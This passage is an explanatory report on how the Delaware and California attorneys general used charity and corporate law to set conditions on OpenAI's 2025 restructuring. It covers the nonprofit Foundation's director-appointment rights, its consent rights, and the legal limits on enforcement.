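# State attorneys general as overseers of AI company safety: the 2025 California and Delaware conditions on OpenAI

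## OpenAI's restructuring and the two officials who reviewed it

OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the charity in charge of a fairly conventional business. The same day, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California announced that they would not oppose the restructuring. Each had spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's plans. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions, including that the charity keeps the power to appoint the company's directors and that a committee of the charity's board can stop the release of an AI model. Both officials used powers over charities and corporations that long predate AI, rather than an AI safety statute.

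A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and sues in the state's name. In both Delaware and California, the attorney general is elected. The job includes supervising charities on the public's behalf, because the people a charity exists to help are usually too many and too scattered to sue for themselves.

A charity like OpenAI is a nonprofit corporation with no stockholders, and it must use its property for the purpose stated in its founding documents. Lawyers call that property charitable assets, and directors who let it be diverted to private owners breach a legal duty.

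A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the business materially affects. Stockholders, but not members of the public, can sue if they think the directors have struck that balance wrongly.

OpenAI's beneficiaries are about as broad a group as a charity can have. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice identified them as "all of humanity", with Attorney General Jennings as their representative.

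### A charity with a business under it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its certificate of incorporation stated that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose and that none of it would ever benefit a private person. That purpose was originally to fund AI research and distribute the results for the public's benefit. OpenAI later reworded it as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which OpenAI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The charity registered to do business in California in January 2016, joined the California attorney general's registry of charities in 2017, and has its headquarters there. Both attorneys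 general therefore had a claim to supervise it, Jennings because Delaware law created it and Bonta because it worked and held its assets in California.

Backers had announced an endowment of $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving $137 million in cash, plus computing credits. By 2019 the organisation estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than any charity was going to raise in donations, so it set up a for-profit unit underneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees in that unit could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the unit, and investors agreed in writing that the mission came before their profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and billions more later.

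In November 2023 the board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned, and the directors whom the petitioners regard as the mission's defenders resigned. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies took the episode as proof that the board could not govern the business against the wishes of people with a financial stake in it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that the employees' support for Altman was sincere and that the nonprofit came out stronger, with five new independent directors and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. Both accounts fit the events, but they lead to very different views of what "nonprofit control" is worth, and that disagreement underlies everything the two attorneys general later negotiated.

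The pressure for a new structure came from investors. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that, at the scale of capital it now needed, investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In May 2025, its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds, and that the money OpenAI did raise came on condition that it change its structure soon. According to Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion if it had not restructured.

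Not everyone accepted that the old structure was a real obstacle. Lovely cites Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, who argued that a cap of 100 times the capital invested hardly constrains fundraising. Lovely's own argument seems more telling to me because it explains the investors' behaviour. A cap that high only matters if OpenAI succeeds enormously, so investors who insist on removing it must think such success is a realistic possibility.

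### The inquiries and the first plan

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to move its core business out of the nonprofit's control. Jennings opened her review on 9 October. Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, had sued to stop the restructuring, and Jennings disclosed her review in a brief she filed in that case around the new year. Law360 reported the disclosure in *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

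California's inquiry is harder to date. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), published by the California Department of Justice in October 2025, Bonta described an investigation over "the last year and a half". That would put its start in spring 2024, some months before the Reuters report. The first step on the public record is a letter of 6 December 2024, which The Markup described in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. In the letter, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin asked OpenAI to explain by 8 January how it planned to restructure, what its assets were worth and how it would transfer them out of the nonprofit.

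OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit unit would become a Delaware PBC, which would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent advisers and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The Markup noted at the time that OpenAI had not said outright that control would move to the PBC, but Jennings's office later said the first proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business.

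### Spring 2025: the petitions and the change of plan

Two groups of opponents wrote to the attorneys general in April with different demands. On 9 April a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity petitioned Bonta. *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) puts its membership at about 60 nonprofits and labour advocates. The coalition asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets, and move them to one or more nonprofits independent of OpenAI. It wanted the assets moved because it believed the board had already shown that it could not protect the charity. Its model was California's requirement in the 1990s that health providers converting to for-profit companies endow independent foundations.

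The former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI experts who signed Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) eight days later wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business. They argued that control over a leading AI developer serves the mission better than any sum of money could. They also told the two officials that the nonprofit's directors, unlike those of a freestanding PBC, owe the public duties that an attorney general can enforce. If the business passed to a PBC outside the nonprofit's control, they warned, Jennings and Bonta would lose their authority over the part of OpenAI that builds the technology.

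Meanwhile, Bonta's office refused Musk's request for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. OpenAI submitted the refusal to the federal court on 15 April in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest. The office continued its own review.

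On 5 May OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC and become a large stockholder in it. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office likewise credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. How much the officials influenced the decision is uncertain, because both sides had reasons to give this account and Musk's suit was also pending. Still, the claim deserves considerable weight because OpenAI and one of the officials reviewing it agreed on the cause.

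The same announcement removed the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not now that there were many. Everyone would hold ordinary stock instead. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025) welcomed the new plan as possibly "a step in the right direction" and asked for details.

OpenAI answered the April petition on 15 May, ten days after changing the plan the petitioners had attacked. That timing made the reply easier to write. Its lawyers could call it simply untrue that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, which was correct of the May plan and much less so of the December one. They also made arguments that did not depend on the date:

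- The nonprofit's charitable assets consisted mainly of its stake in the for-profit unit. It had received part of that stake in 2019 in exchange for property, at a price based on an independent valuation, so nobody had diverted anything.
- Charities may own businesses that make other people money. The Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser, works this way.
- The health cases of the 1990s rested on a California statute specific to health facilities.

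OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue over whether Bonta had authority over a Delaware charity or which state's law applied. They said the questions were not worth addressing while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. OpenAI did not concede Bonta's authority in that reply, and nobody had to decide the question.

### The letter of September 2025

While the talks went on, the two officials also complained about chatbot safety. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and other firms about children's exposure to AI chatbots, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). On 5 September, after reports that several young people who used ChatGPT had died, Bonta and Jennings sent their own letter to OpenAI's board. "The recent deaths are unacceptable,"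 they wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They told the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

An attorney general who objects to a harmful product ordinarily uses consumer protection law. The two officials instead argued that a charity's founding purpose required it to keep a commercial chatbot safe. They could not have made this argument to most of the other firms that received the August letter.

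The attorneys general also had unusual leverage. OpenAI told reporters that it was introducing parental controls and working on software to estimate users' ages. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports Bonta's remark that the company had an incentive beyond user safety to make such changes, because its restructuring was still under review. On 27 October, the date on the California agreement, OpenAI announced further changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. Lovely thinks these measures, along with the private negotiations, helped persuade the attorneys general not to sue, which is a reasonable inference from the sequence of events.

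### The decisions of 28 October 2025

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction, which the parties called a recapitalization, on 10 and 13 October. By then Jennings had retained outside counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, as financial adviser to examine it. On 28 October she issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The nonprofit was renamed OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the company had made several changes because of the talks with the two offices.

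When the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Special shares let the Foundation alone appoint the company's directors, even though it owns a minority of the stock.

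Whether the nonprofit's 26% stake was a fair exchange depends on how valuable one expects OpenAI to become. According to the San Francisco Foundation, the nonprofit could expect no profits for years under the old structure, and no more than 2% for the foreseeable future after that. In most ordinary futures, then, an immediate quarter of the stock is much better. The old claim was worth more only if investors reached their profit caps. Lovely works through one such case, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. With the caps in place, Microsoft would have received under 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. He considers the outcome a relative win on governance but an enormous loss on the caps. The warrant recovers some of that loss. Still, it is awkward that a charity whose purpose concerns the arrival of AGI gave up the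 claim that would have paid most if AGI arrived.

In return for commitments from OpenAI, each attorney general agreed not to oppose its recapitalization, a narrower concession than approval. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed under the state's charity supervision law, Bonta agreed that he "shall not object" to the transaction, provided that OpenAI had supplied accurate information and left out no material facts. He reserved all his other rights. Neither attorney general had a licensing regulator's power to decide whether a firm may develop AI and to withdraw that permission later, and OpenAI did not need their permission to train or release a model.

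## What charitable and corporate law lets an attorney general do

### Why a charity needs a public enforcer

A stockholder who thinks the directors are wasting a company's money can sell the shares, vote against the directors or sue them. Nobody in a charity has quite the same powers. The donors have given their money away, and the directors are the people who need oversight. The people the charity exists to help usually lack standing, meaning a court will not hear their case, because their interest in the charity is no different from anyone else's. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so a judge who let one of them sue would have to let anyone sue.

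English common law gave the beneficiaries' claim to a public officer, and American states adopted the arrangement. Because the attorney general stands in for the beneficiaries, most of the office's powers over charities can be understood as ones a representative would need. The beneficiaries never see the accounts, so the attorney general must be able to demand them. The office also needs advance notice before a charity parts with property, because the property is much harder to recover afterward. And it must be able to sue directors who misuse the property or neglect their duties, because quite possibly nobody else can.

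This also lets the attorney general decide whether others may sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused to let Musk do so, writing that he had not adequately shown a benefit to the public and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, as Tong reported. Musk had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit two months earlier. He still had his own federal lawsuit, in which the parties disputed whether his early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust. Groups that had not donated could only write letters. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, sent Bonta four about OpenAI between January and September 2024, and later two more to him and Jennings together.

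### California: investigation, notice and suit

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the state's Government Code, sets out the attorney general's role. Section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities follow their founding documents, and protecting their assets.

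Section 12581 of the Government Code applies the act to all charitable corporations. Section 12582.1 defines a charitable corporation to include any "similar foreign corporation doing business or holding property in this State" for charitable purposes, where "foreign" means from another state. OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, seems to fit this definition comfortably. The October 2025 memorandum of the California Department of Justice cites sections 12582.1 and 12588 for Bonta's authority over out-of-state charities. Section 12588 grants the power to investigate, but it doesn't mention out-of-state charities and covers them only because of the definition in section 12582.1.

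Under section 12588 of the California Government Code, the attorney general may investigate a charity's "transactions and relationships" to find out whether it is carrying out its purposes, even without prior suspicion of wrongdoing. The attorney general may order the charity, its agents or any "other person", which would include an investor or a business partner, to testify under oath and produce papers.

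The wording narrows this a little. A witness has to appear only in a county where they live or where the state finds them, so the section works best on people in California. The listed documents are mostly financial, including books, documents of title and evidence of "assets, liabilities, receipts, or disbursements". The list also includes memoranda and papers, which ought to cover a safety review of an AI model, but a company could dispute the review's relevance. Bonta's office raised only financial matters in its first letter to OpenAI. According to The Markup (2025), Deputy Attorney General Lamerdin cited the clauses that dedicate OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose and his office's responsibility for "assets held in charitable trust".

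California's nonprofit corporation law has a similar provision. *Examination By Attorney General*, in the 2007 edition of the California Code, makes a nonprofit corporation "subject at all times to examination" and lets the attorney general sue to correct any departure from its purposes. But that part of the law mainly covers corporations formed in California, so the Supervision Act is a safer legal basis for overseeing OpenAI.

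The same problem affects the rules on notice. Section 5913 of the Corporations Code requires a charity to tell the attorney general in writing 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is part of its ordinary activities or the attorney general waives the rule. The California Code of Regulations, in its *General Provisions and Definitions for Notices and Requests*, fills in the details:

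- "Substantially all" means 75% of the value of the charity's assets, measured by either book value or market value, at the time of the notice or at any point in the six months before it.
- A charity cannot avoid the rule by splitting one deal into several, because the attorney general counts related transactions together.
- The notice must contain all material facts, including any opposition the charity knows about or expects. If an insider could gain from the deal, the charity must also describe the alternatives its board considered and explain why it rejected them.
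- An incomplete notice does not count as filed.

These rules would have suited the OpenAI transaction well, but it is doubtful that section 5913 applied to it. According to a summary by the California Attorney General, the rule covers "any California public benefit corporation". In California that term means a charity, although Delaware uses almost the same words for a type of for-profit company. A Delaware charity could argue that it was not a California public benefit corporation. Section 16110 of the Probate Code, in force by the start of 2025, imposes the same 20-day duty on any trustee who holds assets "subject to a charitable trust", wherever the trustee is from. But it would apply to OpenAI only if OpenAI were such a trustee, and in May 2025 its lawyers were careful not to accept that all of its assets were in trust.

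Nobody had to resolve this, because OpenAI gave notice anyway. It closed the deal only 18 days after its first notice, so presumably either Bonta waived the last few days or the two sides did not think the 20-day rule required the notice. The memorandum removes part of the doubt for the future, since it contractually requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice of certain major changes.

Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. California law does give a veto over some other transactions. Under section 5914 of the Corporations Code, a nonprofit that runs a hospital needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material part of its assets to a for-profit buyer. A charity also needs consent to merge with an ordinary business, according to the text of section 6010 in the Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California*.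 The OpenAI transaction fitted neither category. The nonprofit survived, did not merge, and exchanged its interest in one subsidiary for shares in another. Bonta therefore promised not to object instead of issuing a consent.

Section 12598 lists the laws the attorney general can use in a lawsuit, including the nonprofit corporation law, the trust provisions of the Probate Code, the state's unfair competition law and a few criminal provisions. Under the same section, the state can recover its legal fees and the cost of its experts, and a court can make individual defendants pay a share as well as the charity. But a court may award the charity its costs if the suit was frivolous or in bad faith. The attorney general can also suspend or revoke a charity's registration for violating the act, subject to the state's rules on administrative hearings. This is a serious threat to a charity that lives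 on donations. OpenAI stopped depending on donations years ago, so the penalty would have harmed its reputation more than its income.

The harshest remedy is involuntary dissolution. In one of its letters to Bonta, Public Citizen pointed out that sections 6510 and 6511 of the Corporations Code let his office seek dissolution when a nonprofit fails to carry out its purposes. But OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and normally only the state of incorporation can end a corporation's legal existence.

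### Delaware: common law and the charter

Delaware has far less written law on the subject, and Jennings's authority over charities comes mostly from the common law. The corporation law in the Delaware Code adds little. Section 271, which governs the sale of all or substantially all of a corporation's assets, requires votes by the board and by the stockholders or members, but not notice to the attorney general. Section 273 mentions the attorney general only to require that a charity send her office a copy, within a week, of any petition to end a joint venture that two equal owners can no longer agree about.

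Jennings had no equivalent of California's 20-day rule in Delaware's section on asset sales. The Delaware Department of Justice says she opened her review "in reaction to news" of OpenAI's plans. A charity that attracted less press coverage might have finished its deal before her office heard of it.

Delaware's attorney general did have the right to sue for the beneficiaries in the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, where judges decide cases without a jury. The court can block a transaction while it considers whether the directors have breached their duties. Delaware's attorneys general have long sued nonprofits there. In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954), for example, Attorney General H. Albert Young sued an organisation that had been a Delaware corporation for less than a year.

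Section 284 gives the attorney general a more drastic power. If a corporation abuses, misuses or fails to use its powers, the attorney general can file a complaint asking the Court of Chancery to revoke its charter, the document that brings a corporation into legal existence. If the court revokes the charter, it can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the corporation's affairs and make whatever orders about the assets it finds "just and equitable". The section applies to "any corporation", so it covers OpenAI Group PBC as well as the Foundation.

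Public Citizen urged Jennings in December 2024 to use this power, arguing that OpenAI had misused its corporate powers by failing to uphold its nonprofit purpose. It wanted OpenAI's assets to go to a new, completely separate charity. The word "misuse" could plausibly cover a charity that has come to serve private investors. But according to Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), courts use the remedy rarely and only where an organisation's crimes are "severe and continual". OpenAI's conduct up to 2025 was not comparable to that of the casebook's example, Backpage.com, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation.

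Revoking the nonprofit's charter would also have defeated Jennings's aim of keeping the nonprofit in control of the business. Public Citizen did not mind losing the nonprofit, because it thought the nonprofit had been a "rubber stamp" since November 2023 and that other charities would do the job better. For anyone who wanted to save the nonprofit, section 284 was close to useless, except as something to raise in a negotiation.

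### Whose law applies to a Delaware charity in California

Because the two states' authority overlaps, a court must determine which state's law applies, a question OpenAI and its opponents approached very differently. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a court applies the law of the state of incorporation to the relations between a corporation, its directors and its stockholders or members. The doctrine is meant to keep directors from owing conflicting duties in Delaware and California. If it governs the whole case, a California judge would have to use Delaware law to decide what OpenAI's directors owe to the nonprofit.

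The coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation told Bonta that the doctrine did not apply and that all of OpenAI, Inc.'s assets were in charitable trust. If that is right, the case is mainly about California property held for a public purpose, which is much harder to call an internal matter between a company and its directors. The petitioners relied on California cases such as *Lynch v. Spilman*, a 1967 decision about a nonprofit that had allegedly given charitable property to its own members for nothing.

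OpenAI's lawyers replied that such cases were nothing like theirs. Another, from 1953, also concerned a charity's property going to its members, and one from 1999 concerned telemarketers who raised money under false pretences. OpenAI had received a stake in return for its property. The distinction is factually fair, at least if the 2019 valuation was sound. But it does not really answer the petitioners' legal argument, because a judge could find both that OpenAI held everything in trust and that it had received a fair price.

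OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue about the doctrine itself. Denying Bonta's authority would have invited him to prove it in court, and conceding it would have kept OpenAI from contesting it later.

The October 2025 memorandum defines the nonprofit directors' duties under Delaware law but sends disputes about the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI expressly accepts. Its recitals also describe the Supervision Act as covering foreign nonprofits "such as the NFP", meaning OpenAI's nonprofit. A recital carries less weight than a promise, but OpenAI would now have some trouble arguing in court that the act does not apply to it.

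The question remains open for claims outside the memorandum, since both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation. If a future California attorney general accused the directors of a breach in an unrelated transaction, OpenAI could make the argument it held back in 2025. The choice of law probably matters less than the amount of argument about it suggests, because both states expect charity directors to act with loyalty and care. It does matter for the additional provisions in California's statutes, such as the detailed rules on transactions in which a director has a personal interest.

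### What a court would be reluctant to enforce

If directors inform themselves, have no personal stake and act in good faith, a court will ordinarily let their decision stand even if it thinks the decision was poor. An attorney general who sues over a breach of duty therefore has to show more than bad judgement.

Public Citizen's letter of September 2025 sets out the case against OpenAI's directors in some detail. Its complaints include that OpenAI supported AI regulation in 2023 but by 2025 was asking the federal government to override state regulation, and that the nonprofit's board recruited a senior BlackRock executive whose experience was commercial. Public Citizen reads both as signs that OpenAI had come to put profit first, and it may well be right. But a court would almost certainly treat them as decisions for the board to make, and Public Citizen itself accepts that OpenAI may advocate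 any views it likes.

In its letter, Public Citizen also objected to a deal involving Merge Labs, a brain-to-computer interface company. According to press reports it cited, Altman planned to co-found the company in his personal capacity while OpenAI's venture arm invested in it. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and probably would have had a financial stake in Merge Labs. Public Citizen acknowledged that the details were unclear. If the reports were right, this is the kind of conflict of interest that charity law ordinarily covers, and a judge would examine the deal far more closely than a change of policy on regulation.

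AI safety decisions mostly resemble the first two complaints. Charity law is also hard to apply to them because it protects a charity's purpose, and OpenAI's purpose contains no technical standard, such as how many weeks of testing a model needs or what level of risk is too high for release.

OpenAI's purpose does not clearly favor caution. Its lawyers, quoting its charter, told Bonta that to be effective OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". On that reading, a board that delays a model and falls behind competitors could be failing the mission. The open letter from Not for Private Gain argued instead that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, building AGI is not its mission. Both readings are arguable, and a judge who had to choose would probably defer to any board that had considered the matter seriously. An attorney general would have the strongest case if the board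 had not considered it at all, or if directors with money at stake had made the decision.

An attorney general has less legal power over decisions that belong to the for-profit company. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance several interests but does not specify how much weight to give each. Under section 365, a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it, which is true of very few decisions.

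Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, though shares worth $2 million are enough if the stock trades on an exchange. OpenAI is private, so the 2% threshold applies. The value of the Foundation's stake at closing implies that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion, so plaintiffs would have needed about $10 billion of stock between them. Jennings and Bonta own none, and people whom the company harms have only whatever other claims the harm gives them.

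The Foundation does meet the threshold, and its directors are subject to charity law. An attorney general cannot sue the company's directors for striking the balance badly, but can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties to the charity's public purpose, for instance by ignoring misconduct at a company whose directors they can dismiss. However, the usual deference to directors applies to the Foundation's board too.

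The two attorneys general also bargained for a change to the balancing duty. At their insistence, the company's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, as Not for Private Gain noted in its November 2025 assessment. PBC law would not have required this.

### How a power to sue becomes a power to bargain

OpenAI had reason for the concessions it made, even though Jennings and Bonta could not forbid the transaction by themselves and might have lost if they had sued. The threat of a suit could be expensive even if OpenAI expected to win.

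A suit would first have created uncertainty for investors, who would not have known whether a court would block the restructuring, or allow it and later order part of it undone. Lawyers could not have reassured them much, because the law was unsettled on which state's rules applied, whether the assets were in trust, and what the nonprofit's old claim on future profits was worth. These open questions made a suit risky for both OpenAI and the attorneys general.

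Delay also threatened OpenAI's funding. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that tens of billions of dollars promised by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, depended on OpenAI's conversion. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta about the conditions on its recent funding to show why the restructuring was necessary, but this also showed him how much a delay would hurt the company. If, purely for illustration, a lawsuit had a one in ten chance of triggering the $26.6 billion repayment that Lovely described, the expected cost would be about $2.7 billion, before counting the investors who would stay away in the meantime. Even if the true figure were much smaller, commitments about board seats, notices and safety procedures would seem cheap by comparison.

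A suit on the eve of closing would have unsettled OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft as well as its share ownership. Fortune (2025) described Delaware's decision as a "critical regulatory hurdle" and reported it alongside the agreement, in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The attorneys general had their own reasons to settle. A trial against OpenAI would have been long and costly, and California can recover its costs only if a court orders it at the end. Losing might have been worse than never suing, because a judge could have ruled that Delaware law displaced California's, or that charity law had little to do with AI safety, and other charities would have cited the ruling for years. If the attorneys general had won, the court could have stopped the deal as unfair,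 but it probably would not have designed a safety committee or chosen its chair.

OpenAI and the attorneys general could both do better by agreement than they could expect to do in court, and the final terms include things that no judge would have ordered. The clearest example is unrelated to safety. In the memorandum, OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California, subject to the boards' duties and the mission, and the recitals mention jobs and tax revenue. Charity law does not entitle California to the head office of a Delaware company, but Bonta could ask for it because OpenAI wanted something from him. It is reasonable to feel uneasy that an official who represents all of humanity was also negotiating for his state's economy, although nothing in the terms shows that he gave up a safety condition to get this one.

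The same logic explains why the timing mattered so much. An attorney general who went to court before 28 October would have been asking it to delay a deal, but one who went afterwards would have to ask it to take apart a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whose investors had bought or exchanged their shares on the understanding that neither state objected.

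## How the nonprofit keeps control of the company

The Foundation owns all of the company's Class N common stock, which lets it choose the whole board and block certain changes to the company's basic rules. In an ordinary corporation, a stockholder with the Foundation's 26% stake could influence the choice of directors but not dictate it.

### Appointing and removing directors

Under paragraph 2 of the California Department of Justice's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. The board may also remove directors, but the paragraph does not describe that power as "sole". By contrast, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarised Delaware's announcement as giving the nonprofit sole power to do both.

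Stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's certificate of incorporation. Stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any 12-month period.

At closing, stockholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the shares. If each share carries one vote and every holder votes, they would have needed about nine in ten of their own votes to dismiss a director the Foundation wanted to keep. Microsoft could have blocked the dismissal by voting with the Foundation. Investors would also gain fairly little by removing a director, because the Foundation appoints the successor. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose all three replacements.

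Not For Private Gain still objects that investors could use the vote against directors who seem too attached to the mission. That could happen to an individual director, but the high threshold makes it unlikely as long as the Foundation keeps a large stake and has no dispute with Microsoft.

### Six changes the Foundation can refuse

A right to appoint directors is worth little if the company can work around it. Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the company therefore needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

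- amends its corporate governance guidelines;
- amends the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission;
- agrees to or completes a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in investment agreements usually covers mergers and sales in which control changes hands;
- issues more Class N stock;
- creates or issues other stock with a vote in the election of directors;
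- changes its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

Most of these block a particular way around the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors. Without the third, the company's board could sell the business to a new corporation whose directors the Foundation does not choose. Without the fourth, it could issue Class N shares to an investor, who would then share the Foundation's power.

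The fifth item exempts Class B common stock that the company issues in an acquisition, as well as the authorization of more Class B stock. The exemption would be unnecessary if Class B shares could never carry a vote on directors, so it may be a small gap in the protection. Paragraph 7 leaves the details to the "definitive documents," so the size of the gap depends on them.

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or an amendment that materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock. The Delaware Department of Justice secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a broader and vaguer phrase.

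None of the six items covers the ordinary running of the business. The company can dismiss its chief executive, sign a supply contract, lobby against a bill or sell ordinary shares without the Foundation's written approval. If the Foundation disagrees, it can replace the directors, which is a drastic response to most business decisions. Not For Private Gain calls the nonprofit's earlier position "management-level" control and the new one a significant downgrade. However, a committee of the Foundation's board has its own power over safety decisions.

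The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence excluded it, so the board could have decided not to commercialise it. The board was also to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that decision would effectively have ended the partnership with Microsoft. *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that an independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft also keeps some commercial rights through 2032, even to products that come after AGI. This seems a larger loss of control than anything in the voting rules, because the charity's mission is about AGI.

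Paragraph 4 of the memorandum requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise doesn't legally bind the company, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The Foundation can appoint directors who would honour the promise, but has no separate right to enforce it.

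### What happens when the company sells more shares

OpenAI needs enormous amounts of capital, so the Foundation's percentage will probably keep falling as the company sells new shares. Suppose the Foundation holds 26 of the company's 100 shares, and the company sells 10 new ones to investors. The Foundation now holds 26 of 110, or about 23.6%. If the company was worth $500 billion and the investors paid a fair price, the sale brought in $50 billion, and the Foundation's 23.6% of $550 billion is worth the same $130 billion as its stake before the sale.

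The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes with its Class N stock and does not depend on what percentage of the company it owns. The only effect on its control is in a vote to remove directors, where the other stockholders would now need about 87% of their own votes instead of 90%.

The company has since sold far more stock than that. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, it raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, a 26% stake would have fallen to about 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives a similar value for the Foundation's stake, close to $200 billion.

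### The Foundation may give the stock up

The Foundation keeps the appointment right and the six consents only as long as it holds the Class N stock. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish that stock, "if ever".

Founders of technology companies often hold special voting shares that lapse after some years or once the founder's stake gets too small. Paragraph 2 contains no such trigger, so investors can't wait for the Foundation's control to expire. But it lets the Foundation's directors end that control by their own vote, without the consent of either attorney general. The Foundation would probably have to give 21 days' notice, since surrendering the stock looks like a change of control. However, Paragraph 19 refers to "consenting to" such a change, and lawyers could dispute whether a charity consents to its own decision.

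The remaining restraint is charity law. Paragraph 5 restates the directors' duties of loyalty and care to the Foundation, the mission and the public, and directors who gave away control of a leading AI developer would almost certainly breach them. A sale is harder to judge, because the directors might argue that tens of billions of dollars for medical research would serve humanity better than the right to appoint a board. An attorney general who disagreed would have to persuade a court that no loyal and careful board could reach that conclusion. The court would scrutinize the decision more closely if the directors stood to gain from it.

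### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

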